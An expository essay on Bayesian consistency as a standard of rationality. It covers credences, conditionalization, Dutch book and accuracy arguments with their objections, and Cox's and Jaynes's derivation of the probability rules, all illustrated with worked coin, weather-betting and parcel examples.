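# Consistency as a standard for rational agents, and where it breaks down

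## What consistency asks of an agent

Most judgments about whether a person is being rational depend on her situation, including what she has seen, what she wants, and what the world around her is like. Consistency is meant to be a standard that can be applied without knowing any of that. It requires her beliefs and desires to fit together, whatever they are. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have expressed this requirement mathematically, mostly under the name "Bayesian", after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. Economists relied on it most. According to *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004), economists in the twentieth century stopped specifying what a rational person should think or do, and required only internal consistency.

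Decision theorists usually speak of agents, meaning anything that can deliberate and act, most often a person. They use consistency as an optimality standard, which describes the best performance without necessarily giving a method for reaching it. Similarly, every chess position has a move that is at least as good as any other against perfect play. Choosing such a move is an exact standard, even when no player can work out which move meets it.

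### Beliefs at one time

Suppose a box holds two coins, one fair and one weighted to land heads three times in four. Nora takes a coin without looking and is about to toss it twice.

Nora's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. She has no reason to favor either coin, so her credence that she holds the weighted one is 0.5. The weighted coin lands heads with probability 0.75, so her credence in "weighted coin, and the first toss lands heads" is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The same multiplication gives 0.125 for the weighted coin and tails, 0.25 for the fair coin and heads, and 0.25 for the fair coin and tails.

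Those four numbers obey the probability axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives in roughly this form:

- P(A) is never less than 0.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

By the last axiom, Nora's credence in heads on the first toss must be 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625, and her credence in tails must be 0.375. If her credence in tails were instead 0.5, the two would add up to more than 1, and she would be inconsistent whichever coin she holds and however it lands.

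Credences that obey the axioms are called "coherent". The term comes from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who applied it to credences that no set of bets can turn into a certain loss; a theorem shows that these are exactly the credences that obey the axioms. It is less clear whether incoherence is also a kind of inconsistency in the logician's sense, and the encyclopedia leaves the question open. Two statements are inconsistent when they cannot both be true, but a credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false, so the comparison with logic needs an argument. The best-known arguments for the axioms start from betting losses and from rules for plausible reasoning.

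### Beliefs over time

Credences can also be conditional. Nora's credence in A given B is the share of her credence in B that also falls on A:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is not 0.

Her credence that the coin is weighted, given heads on the first toss, is therefore 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. A little algebra turns the definition into Bayes' theorem, where H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence:

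P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

With Nora's numbers this is 0.75 × 0.5 / 0.625, which is 0.6 again.

Now she tosses the coin and sees heads. Under the rule called conditionalization, or Bayesian updating, when she learns E and nothing more, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the change into two steps. She sets her credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies her remaining credences by a common factor (here 1.6) so that they sum to 1.

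| Possibility | Before the toss | After seeing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted coin, heads | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Weighted coin, tails | 0.125 | 0 |
| Fair coin, heads | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin, tails | 0.25 | 0 |

The odds between the two surviving possibilities are still 3 to 2 after the toss. That seems right, since she saw only a head and both possibilities include one.

Bayes' theorem relates the credences Nora holds at a single moment, while conditionalization relates her current credences to her earlier ones. She could accept the theorem, see heads, and jump to a credence of 0.9 in the weighted coin and 0.1 in the fair one. Her credences would satisfy the axioms both before and after the toss. Only the change between them would violate conditionalization, so consistency over time needs a separate defense.

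An agent's prior is the set of credences she holds before the evidence in question arrives. Nora's prior for the weighted coin was 0.5. Tom, who is watching, suspects that she felt for the lighter coin, so his prior is 0.1. Seeing the same head raises his credence to about 0.14. Both are coherent and conditionalize correctly, and their credences differ only because their priors did.

### Choices and plans

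To get from beliefs to choices, decision theory adds utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is by the agent's own lights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where such numbers could come from. Suppose you like Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam, and you would as soon have a holiday in Bangkok as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then if Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok counts as 0.75. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

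EU(option) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × u(outcome).

If an agent's preferences obey a short list of axioms, the agent ranks options as if it were using this formula. One axiom, for example, rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Theorists call preferences that obey these axioms coherent too.

Suppose a friend offers Nora a ticket that costs $6 and pays $10 if the second toss lands heads, and suppose every dollar is worth the same to her. Before any toss, her credence that the second will land heads is 0.625, so the ticket is worth 25 cents more than its price. If the first toss lands heads, her credence rises to 0.65 and the ticket is worth 50 cents more than its price. If the first toss lands tails, her credence falls to about 0.58 and the ticket is worth about 17 cents less than its price.

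If the friend lets her wait for the first toss before deciding, Nora can choose a policy, a plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation. She has four options. In expectation, buying whatever happens is worth 25 cents, never buying is worth nothing, buying only after tails loses 6 cents, and buying only after heads is worth 31 cents. Buying only after heads is therefore the best policy, and she will still want to follow it once she has seen the toss. After tails, her new credences make the bet a bad one, so she declines as planned.

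This agreement between plan and later choice is called dynamic consistency. A dynamically consistent agent carries out the plan she earlier judged best, with no wish to revise it along the way. Nora is consistent because the value of a policy is the probability of heads times what the policy earns after heads, plus the probability of tails times what it earns after tails, so she can maximize the total by maximizing each part. More generally, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) state in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* that, for agents who maximize expected utility, Bayesian updating guarantees dynamic consistency and dynamic consistency requires Bayesian updating.

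But the argument assumes that nothing Nora would have done after heads affects what she gets after tails. Economists pair dynamic consistency with consequentialism, which Galanis (2021) describes as the property that preferences ignore past actions, forgone payoffs and events that did not occur. An expected-utility maximizer who conditionalizes ordinarily has both properties, but agents who are averse to unknown odds generally have to give up one of them.

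An agent whose beliefs are coherent can also fail to follow its best plan because its preferences change. Homer's Ulysses would most like to sail past the sirens unbound, hear them and go home. But he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, and he reaches Ithaca humiliated. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory calls the choice wise given his forecast, but adds that he still does worse over the whole voyage than if he had sailed unbound and then continued home. His credences are coherent and accurate throughout, but his preferences change. Some theorists reply that an agent should be "resolute" and stick to the plan that looked best at the outset. Their critics ask what it could mean to choose against one's own all-things-considered preferences for the sake of a plan.

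### Standards inside and outside the agent

All of these demands are internal standards, which measure an agent against her own credences and preferences. Her choice should be best by her own prior, and she should avoid dominated options, those that some available alternative beats in every possible case. External standards measure her against the world. Her credences should be accurate and calibrated, so that about seven in ten of the things she believes to degree 0.7 are true, and she should eventually succeed in the environment she is actually in.

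*The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor 2026) observes that the standard arguments for Bayesian norms use only internal standards. Even the arguments about accuracy concern *expected* accuracy, which the agent calculates from her own, possibly highly unreliable, credences. A common external measure is the Brier score, which in Beddor's version is 1 minus the squared distance between a credence and the truth, with truth counted as 1 and falsehood as 0. Suppose the coin turns out to be the fair one. Nora's credence of 0.6 in "weighted" then scores 0.64, and Tom's 0.14 scores 0.98, though no internal standard distinguishes between them. Tom may just have been lucky. If Nora did draw blind, she would outscore him over many repetitions, because her prior, unlike his, matches the odds of the draw.

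Statisticians call an estimator "consistent" when its estimates approach the true value as the amount of data grows. "Convergence to the truth" is a safer name for that property, because an agent can be perfectly consistent in the Bayesian sense without its beliefs ever approaching the truth.

Nora and Tom will often come to agree even if they start with different priors. Each head multiplies the odds on the weighted coin by 1.5 and each tail halves them, whatever the prior. After 100 tosses with 75 heads, the evidence has multiplied the odds by about 480,000, and both are more than 99.99% sure that the coin is weighted. Cole Wyeth thinks that consistency fails as a standard when theorists push it far enough, but he counts this sort of agreement in favor of Bayesian theory. His *what makes a theory of intelligence useful* tests a theory by whether an agent could learn from its actual world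 whatever the theory leaves unspecified, and it notes that different priors tend to converge quickly. But they can converge on a hypothesis only if each gives it a credence above 0. If Tom had begun with a credence of 0 in the weighted coin, it would have stayed at 0 after every toss, because Bayes' theorem updates a credence by multiplying it.

### Necessary, sufficient, useful

Consistency raises three separate questions: whether it is necessary for rationality, whether it is sufficient, and whether an inconsistent agent can use the standard to improve. Answering one does little to answer the others.

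Gilboa and colleagues argue that rationality does not require Bayesianism, at least in the strong form common in economics, in which an agent has a single prior over everything that could matter to her. They compare a coin you have tossed 1,000 times, with 500 heads, to a coin a stranger has just handed you. Symmetry suggests a credence of 0.5 in heads for both, but you have a great deal of evidence about the first coin and none about the second. A Bayesian can answer that the difference shows up in how the credences change. If you start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, a single head from the stranger's coin raises your credence from 0.5 to about 0.67, while one more head from the familiar coin barely changes it. That seems a fair reply about coins, but it works less well for their other example, the chance of a war, where there is no symmetry to rely on and past wars are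 not repetitions of one experiment. They argue that a Martian who knows nothing about wars on Earth would do better to admit ignorance than to announce 50%.

No human being meets the standard, also a problem, because the axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, including those that nobody has yet proved. Philosophers also disagree about why coherence should matter. Some treat its requirements as distinct from responding correctly to reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* recounts. Others hold that rationality is just responding to reasons and that coherence is a by-product, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*. Worsnip defends the importance of coherence against this second view.

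Whether consistency is sufficient for rationality looks like the easier question. Gilboa and colleagues describe a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him. He is deluded, although he violates no axiom. Beddor describes Ira, who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese. One could forbid certainty about such matters, but a credence of 0.99 would be hardly more sensible. Ira could also update faultlessly from a prior on which each green emerald he sees makes him *less* confident that the next will be green. Decision theorists can fairly reply that they only ever promised a minimal account of rationality. "Subjective" Bayesians accept any coherent prior. "Objective" Bayesians want further constraints, such as spreading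 credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to, but they have trouble agreeing on what those constraints are.

Consistency gives an agent little guidance on how to improve her beliefs. Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 that a coin will land heads and 0.4 that it will land tails. The probability axioms require her to change at least one of these credences. But she could move to 0.7 and 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.4, or even to 0.01 and 0.99. All of these satisfy the axioms equally well, so she would have to get her prior from somewhere else. Gilboa and colleagues similarly complain that a person who sincerely wished to become Bayesian would find no "self-help tools" in the theory.

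## A bettor whose odds do not add up: the Dutch book argument

Ruth has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. A stranger offers her two tickets. One pays $1 if it rains, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry. She values each ticket at 60 cents, so she buys both for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so she will lose 20 cents whether or not it rains.

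Ruth has bought a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by her own credences but that together lose whatever happens. If her credences had been too low, say 0.4 and 0.4, the stranger could have bought the tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1. Unless her two credences add up to exactly 1, as the probability axioms require, he can guarantee himself a profit. Nobody is certain where the name comes from. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in a chapter also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, mentions that seventeenth-century Dutch merchants had a reputation for canniness, but considers the connection speculative.

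### The theorem and its converse

The general result concerns prices, so we first need a way to get someone to state an honest price. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, describes a psychologist who wants to measure Mr B's credence in some event. Mr B names a number q, his betting quotient. The psychologist then chooses a stake S, and Mr B pays q × S for a ticket that returns S if the event happens. She may choose a negative stake, which makes him the seller. Since Mr B doesn't know which side of the bet he will be on when he names q, he has nothing to gain by setting it too high or too low. He is like a share dealer who must name a price before knowing whether the customer wants to buy or sell.

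The Dutch book theorem states that if a person's betting quotients violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients loses money whatever happens. The proof takes the axioms one at a time. If Ruth's price for a ticket is below zero, she will pay someone to take it from her, and she will owe that person more money if the ticket wins. If she prices a $1 ticket on a logical truth at 90 cents, she will sell it at that price and then have to pay out $1.

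The Dutch book argument for additivity uses three tickets. Suppose Red and Blue are horses in a race that only one horse can win. Ruth has a credence of 0.3 that Red will win, 0.2 that Blue will win, and 0.6 that one or the other will. At prices equal to those credences, she is willing to sell a ticket on Red and a ticket on Blue, and to buy a ticket that pays if either wins.

| Winner | Red ticket, sold for $0.30 | Blue ticket, sold for $0.20 | "Red or Blue" ticket, bought for $0.60 | Ruth's total |
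|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.70 | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Blue | +0.30 | −0.80 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Another horse | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −0.10 |

The payouts always cancel, so only the difference in prices remains. Suppose the single tickets cost p and q and the combined ticket costs r. If r is greater than p + q, she loses r − (p + q). If r is smaller, the bookie reverses every purchase and sale, and she loses (p + q) − r. She avoids a sure loss only if r = p + q, which is the additivity axiom.

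This theorem gives a bettor a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them helps her avoid a sure loss, and it doesn't rule out that everyone is open to one. Hájek points out that everyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, which is no argument for the rule, because everyone who obeys it will die too. The converse theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, shows that obeying the axioms does help. If betting quotients obey them, no finite set of bets at those quotients loses in every case. This is because each bet at a bettor's own price has an expected value of zero by her credences. If her credences are coherent, the expected value of a package of such bets is the sum of their expected values, so it is also zero, whereas a package that lost in every case would have a negative expected value.

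Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this approach independently. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death at 26. De Finetti had a complete theory by 1928 and, as Gillies notes, was the first to publish. Ramsey mentioned the cunning bettor only in passing. His main point was that a person who violates the axioms has inconsistent preferences, so his choices will depend on how someone describes his options. De Finetti identified a person's credences with his betting quotients and made immunity to a Dutch book the definition of coherence. Ramsey measured the stakes in utility, while de Finetti used small sums of money.

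### From a possible loss to irrationality

Hájek lays out the popular version of the argument roughly as follows:

1. Your credences match your betting prices.
2. If your betting prices violate the axioms, there is a Dutch book at those prices.
3. If there is a Dutch book at your prices, a bookie could make you lose whatever happens.
4. If a bookie could do that to you, you are irrational.

The second step is the theorem, and he accepts it. The other three all have problems.

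Take step 4. Ruth may never meet the stranger, and if she does meet him she can decline to bet. People who travel to Venice expose themselves to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, as Hájek observes, and people who stay home do not, but that is hardly a reason to avoid the place. A sensible traveler asks how likely the danger is. A sensible Ruth would ask how many clever bookies live nearby, and the probability axioms cannot answer that for her. (Whether real people do lose money in this way is an empirical matter.)

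Some defenders reply by imagining that Ruth must post odds on everything and let her opponent choose the stakes and sides. Even then, her best odds need not be her best credences. Suppose she must post odds on a mathematical claim that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any number between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, while 0 or 1 might be right. But she could have good reasons to be moderately confident, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intermediate credence would then reflect her evidence better than an extreme one. It is also unclear what kind of irrationality the losses would reveal. David Christensen imagines a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone who violates the axioms. This would make violating them foolish, but it would not show that anything was wrong with the violator's beliefs *as* beliefs.

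Step 3 relies on the package principle, which holds that a collection of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. Ruth would pay 60 cents for either ticket, but she might not pay $1.20 for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to make both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. In an example of Hájek's, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less confident about her mood.

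One could try to repair the principle by paying the bets in utility instead of dollars, which would solve the bus fare problem. But theorists usually derive utilities from preferences that obey certain axioms, using a representation theorem that also yields a probability function. Hájek worries that this makes the Dutch book argument superfluous, because the representation theorem is already an argument for the probability axioms.

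Step 1 also has a problem, because 60 cents may not be a fair price by Ruth's own credences. If she buys the rain ticket, she gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it stays dry. She has a credence of 0.6 in each, so the purchase is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents to her, and she should refuse it. She would pay at most 50 cents for each ticket, which would leave the stranger with no sure profit. The fair price is 60 cents only if the loss is weighted by 0.4, which is 1 minus her credence in rain. That weighting assumes that her credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, but Ruth's add up to 1.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Hedden with drawing attention to this assumption, and concludes that the argument presupposes a significant part of what it is supposed to prove.

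Ramsey would have answered that Ruth's valuation depends on how she does her bookkeeping. If she thinks of the price as money already spent and counts only the dollar she might win, the ticket is worth 0.6 × $1, or 60 cents, after all. That dependence seems bad even if no one ever exploits it.

### Sure gains

Any set of odds that exposes a bettor to a sure loss also makes a sure gain possible. If the stranger *buys* both tickets from Ruth at 60 cents each, she collects $1.20 and pays out $1, a certain gain of 20 cents. A coherent bettor who trades only at her own fair prices can never make a certain gain. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, then the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to violate them. Hájek has called this the Czech book argument.

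He also found a way to break the tie. Bettors accept prices that are better than fair as well as prices they consider exactly fair. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather, and someone offers her both tickets at 45 cents each. She buys them and makes a certain profit of 10 cents. So coherent people can also make sure gains, but only incoherent people will accept packages of bets that are sure to lose, which restores the asymmetry. It does not show that Ruth is worse off in practice, since the bookies she meets may always take the side that loses to her.

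### The book as a symptom

A popular response to all these objections is that the real problem is a fault Ruth had before she met the stranger, and the loss only reveals it. Together, the two tickets pay a dollar tomorrow. She values that dollar at $1 when it is offered outright and at $1.20 when it is offered as two tickets. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency, meaning that she gives conflicting evaluations of the same option.

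Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), agrees that the loss is only a symptom, but thinks Ramsey was wrong to locate the fault in the agent's preferences. Ramsey and de Finetti could treat incoherent beliefs as inconsistent preferences because they defined beliefs in terms of preferences. De Finetti wanted definitions to have a practical test of this kind, and dismissed those without one as "verbal diarrhoea". Few philosophers today would define beliefs in terms of preferences. Christensen asks us to imagine agents who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them is more confident of P than of "P or Q", she has surely made a mistake, and it cannot be in her preferences because she has none.

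Christensen proposes instead that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the person cares to bet at them. Ruth's credence in rain sanctions paying 60 cents for one ticket, and her credence in dry weather sanctions paying 60 cents for the other. Reasoning alone shows that those prices guarantee a loss, so something is wrong with the prices, and therefore with the beliefs that sanction them. Christensen does not claim that this argument is conclusive, and it is not. Ruth's beliefs might sanction each purchase without sanctioning the two together, so the argument still depends on the package principle. He later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. But the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the Dutch book against such an agent shows a defect in the combination of her beliefs and preferences,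 and the same beliefs might be harmless with different preferences.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach tried to tighten the parallel with logic by identifying a person's credence with the odds she regards as fair. An incoherent person then regards a set of odds as fair when they cannot all be fair, much as a person with inconsistent beliefs accepts statements that cannot all be true. But a person's credence can differ from the odds she regards as fair. Someone who knows that a claim is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, might reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in it while knowing that even odds on it are not fair.

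It is also hard to say which losses count as sure. According to most philosophers, water is necessarily H2O, so a bet that it is not H2O loses in every possible world. Yet someone who has not studied chemistry can reasonably be unsure of this. Richard Pettigrew counts a loss as sure only if it occurs in every world that is possible as far as the agent is concerned. Mahtani (2014), in *Dutch books, coherence, and logical consistency*, bases her solution on the definition of logical inconsistency. On her account, an agent is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money overall under every interpretation of the claims involved. Ruth's two tickets lose money whatever "it will rain" means. The bet about water could win if "water" meant something else, so the person who makes it is ignorant but not incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the arguments for the probability axioms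 succeed on this definition. She leaves open whether there is also a Dutch book argument for conditionalization, where the bets are spread over time.

The argument still supports a weaker conclusion than step 4. If an agent uses her credences to value bets in the standard way, incoherence is a defect in her valuations. But it may be reasonable to live with that defect. For example, someone who weighs incomplete evidence for a theorem and ends up less than certain of it violates the axioms, but she does not seem less rational than someone who avoids the violation by refusing to have an opinion.

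### Closer to the truth whatever happens

De Finetti came to prefer a different argument. Howson explains in *Beyond finite additivity* (2024) that de Finetti thought strategic considerations could distort betting odds, and turned instead to a penalty for inaccurate estimates. That penalty is the original Brier score, which adds up the squared distances from the truth instead of subtracting them from 1, so lower is better. Meteorologists have used it to grade forecasts since 1950.

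| Credences in rain and dry weather | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

Ruth's credences are dominated, because 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate whatever the weather does. We can plot her credences as a point in a square, with rain on one axis and dry weather on the other. The truth is at one of two opposite corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. Ruth is off the line, at (0.6, 0.6). If she moves to the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), she gets closer to both corners. By Pythagoras' theorem, her penalty falls by the square of the distance she moves, which is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Squared distances like this one can also measure how incoherent a person is. De Finetti proved that credences are open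 to a Dutch book exactly when some other credences dominate them by the Brier score.

Some ways of becoming coherent are not certain to reduce Ruth's penalty. If she kept her credence in rain at 0.6 and lowered her credence in dry weather to 0.4, her penalty would be 0.32 if it rained but 0.72 if it stayed dry. Coherent credences are certain to give her a lower penalty than her current ones only if her credence in rain is between about 0.49 and 0.51.

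The arguments also work for logical relations other than negation. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, describe a conversation in 2018 about a planned Mars rover. You are 40% confident that it will launch and 30% confident that it will land on Mars. One friend is 90% confident of a launch and 60% confident of a landing. Another friend is 40% confident of a launch and 60% confident of a landing. He shares each credence with somebody reasonable, but the rover cannot land unless it launches, so a landing cannot be more likely than a launch. He will accept $45 for a ticket that costs him $100 if the rover launches, and pay $55 for a ticket that wins him $100 if it lands. He is then $10 down, and if he wins $100 on the landing he also loses $100 on the launch, so he loses at least $10 whatever happens. His credences also give him a Brier penalty of 0.72 if the rover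 launches and fails to land, and 0.52 otherwise, while 50% for both would give him a lower penalty of 0.50 in all three possible cases.

James Joyce and, more recently, Pettigrew have developed de Finetti's result into an argument about rational belief. Someone who wants her credences to be close to the truth should not hold them if she can prove that other credences are certain to be closer. This argument doesn't involve a bookie, prices or preferences for money. But it works only with some measures of distance from the truth. If we add up the distances without squaring them, Ruth's penalty is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whatever happens. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 get the same penalty, so this measure gives her no reason to switch to them.

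Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), argues on independent grounds that plain distance is a bad measure. If you are about to roll a fair die and have a credence of 1/6 in each face, your average penalty by plain distance is 10/36. If you instead had a credence of 0 in every face, your average penalty would be only 6/36, even though you know that one of the faces must come up. Squared distance ranks the two correctly, with a penalty of 5/36 for the credences of 1/6 and 6/36 for the credences of 0.

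Strict propriety is the general property that rules out such cases. A scoring rule is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects her own to score better than any others. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.6. By plain distance, your expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Becoming certain of rain would lower it to 0.4, so you would expect to gain accuracy by jumping to a conclusion without new evidence. The Brier score and the logarithmic penalty are both strictly proper, so neither creates this incentive.

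This argument may assume what it is meant to prove, though Joyce needs less than strict propriety. He assumes that the penalty is finite, changes smoothly as credences change, and falls whenever credences move uniformly closer to the truth. He also assumes that no rival ever does at least as well as a coherent set of credences in every possible case, because any coherent set could be the right one for someone who knew the objective chances. From these assumptions he proves that every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent set. The assumption about rivals does not forbid incoherent credences outright, but he admits that it is surprisingly strong. A skeptic about the axioms may want to resist it, but would then have to say that some coherent credences are irrational whatever the evidence.

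Another objection comes from Aaron Bronfman. If several scoring rules are reasonable and different credences dominate yours under each, no single alternative need be better than yours under every rule. Joyce compares this to a Bostonian who would be better off in Sydney according to one theory of well-being and in Coober Pedy according to another. Both places are in Australia, but if each is worse than Boston according to the other theory, it is not clear that she should move. The objection fails if one rule is correct for the purpose at hand. For pure accuracy Joyce favors the Brier score, partly because credences score better on it both for matching the frequency of truths and for separating truths from falsehoods. Someone who gives 0.5 to every claim and to its negation matches the frequency perfectly but does not separate truths from falsehoods at all.

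### Infinitely many tickets

De Finetti imagined a lottery with a ticket for every whole number, in which each ticket is equally likely to win. If each ticket had the same positive credence, the credences in enough tickets would add up to more than 1. Each ticket must therefore have credence 0, even though one of them is certain to win. The axioms given so far allow this because they only require credences to add up over finitely many possibilities. Countable additivity extends the requirement to infinite lists, which rules out the lottery because the zeros add up to 0 rather than 1.

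Someone with these credences is open to an infinite Dutch book. She would promise, for nothing in return, to pay $1 if ticket 1 wins, $1 if ticket 2 wins, and so on for every ticket, so she is certain to lose a dollar. These credences therefore seem to fail the test that de Finetti made famous, though he thought them reasonable. But no one could make infinitely many bets, and the package principle is even less secure here than in ordinary cases. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne illustrate this with an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. Each piece is worth eating on its own, but eating all of them would be a disaster. They conclude that a perfectly rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

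Rejecting countable additivity also causes a problem, since Lester Dubins showed that it leads to a strongly paradoxical result. Howson argues that a much weaker rule is enough to block the paradox, but that rule also prohibits de Finetti's lottery. He leaves open whether to accept countable additivity itself.

### Coherent and foolish

Neither the betting argument nor the accuracy argument helps anyone choose among coherent credences. Suppose Ruth lives in a desert and becomes coherent by adopting a credence of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in dry weather every day. No one can make a Dutch book against her now, and no other credences dominate hers. But on each dry day her Brier penalty is about 1.96, almost four times what it was when she was incoherent. If a stranger sells her only the rain ticket, at 99 cents, she will nearly always lose the full 99 cents, whereas she used to lose 20 cents on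 the pair of tickets. Hájek remarks that it is better to lose a penny for certain than to face a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

De Finetti used to have his students post odds on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. According to Gillies, the porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football.

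## A reasoner that follows rules: Cox's derivation of probability

The physicist Richard Cox reached the probability axioms without using bets or penalties for inaccuracy. Orthodox statisticians treat a probability as a frequency, such as the share of heads in a long series of tosses. If probabilities can only be frequencies, it is unclear why a belief about a single event, such as rain tomorrow, should obey the same rules. In *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, Cox (1946) tried to derive the rules from two "quite primitive notions" that appeal to common sense and do not mention frequencies.

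Another physicist, Edwin Jaynes, recast the derivation as a design problem. In *Probability theory* (2003), he imagines building a robot to reason about uncertain claims and choosing its rules. He says it should represent degrees of plausibility by real numbers, agree qualitatively with common sense, and be consistent. Consistency means above all that different ways of reaching a conclusion must give the same result. The robot must also use all its relevant evidence and assign the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same. Jaynes concludes in *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* that only the equations of probability theory meet these demands.

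### The robot's rules

Write (A | X) for the plausibility of a claim A given information X. We cannot call it a probability yet, because that is what Cox wants to prove. The claims must be definitely true or false, so "Jim is over six feet tall" qualifies, while "Jim is tall" does not. Cox makes three assumptions:

- (A | X) is a real number, and a higher number means that A is more plausible.
- (A and B | X) = F[(A | B, X), (B | X)] for some function F.
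- (not A | X) = S[(A | X)] for some function S.

Ordinary probabilities fit this pattern, with F(x, y) = xy and S(x) = 1 − x. Cox does not assume these forms but tries to show that F and S must take them, apart from a change of scale.

Suppose B is "the parcel ships today" and A is "the parcel arrives by Friday". Jaynes justifies the choice of inputs by noting that the robot can consider B first. If the parcel doesn't ship today, "A and B" is false, so the robot needs to know how plausible A is only on the assumption that B is true. The separate plausibilities of A and B would not be enough. For example, let A be "this fair coin lands heads". If B is also "it lands heads", "A and B" is as plausible as heads, but if B is "it lands tails", "A and B" is impossible. The separate plausibilities are the same in both cases, so no function of them could give both answers. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing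 a logic of plausible inference*, rules out several other combinations in this way. He admits he cannot rule out functions with extra inputs, and prefers F because it is simpler.

### From logic to arithmetic

Suppose the robot gives "the parcel ships today" a plausibility of 0.6. Given that it ships, "it clears customs" has a plausibility of 0.5, and given both of those, "it arrives by Friday" has a plausibility of 0.9. If F took the average of its inputs, the robot could reach two different plausibilities for all three happening. Combining arrival with customs gives 0.7, and combining that with shipping gives 0.65. Combining customs with shipping first gives 0.55, and combining that with arrival gives 0.725.

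"(A and B) and C" is the same claim as "A and (B and C)", so a consistent robot needs a function that satisfies the associativity equation:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Multiplication satisfies it, and gives 0.27 for the parcel either way. Mathematicians have studied this equation since the early nineteenth century. If F is continuous and strictly increasing in both inputs, there is always an increasing function g for which g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y). Now let w be e raised to the power g. Sums become products, and we get the product rule:

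w(A and B | X) = w(A | B, X) × w(B | X).

The function w only relabels the robot's scale, like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, and leaves the order of plausibilities unchanged. On the new scale, a certain claim has the value 1, because adding it to another claim must not change that claim's value, and an impossible claim has the value 0.

The product rule does not settle the scale completely, since squaring every value would preserve it. Negation supplies the rest. "Not not A" is the same claim as A, so S(S(x)) = x. The robot can also work out "the parcel ships but does not arrive by Friday" in two ways. Let y be the rescaled plausibility that it ships, and x the plausibility that it ships and arrives by Friday. One way is to start with shipping and multiply by the plausibility of not arriving given that it ships, which yields y × S(x/y). The other way is to start with "it is false that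 the parcel both ships and arrives by Friday", which has plausibility S(x), and multiply by the plausibility that it ships given that. The two ways must agree:

y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

With the ordinary rule S(x) = 1 − x, y = 0.6 and x = 0.27, both sides equal 0.33. Any continuous, decreasing S that satisfies these equations becomes 1 − x if we raise w to a suitable power. The resulting function p obeys the sum rule, p(A | X) + p(not A | X) = 1, and additivity follows from the two rules together.

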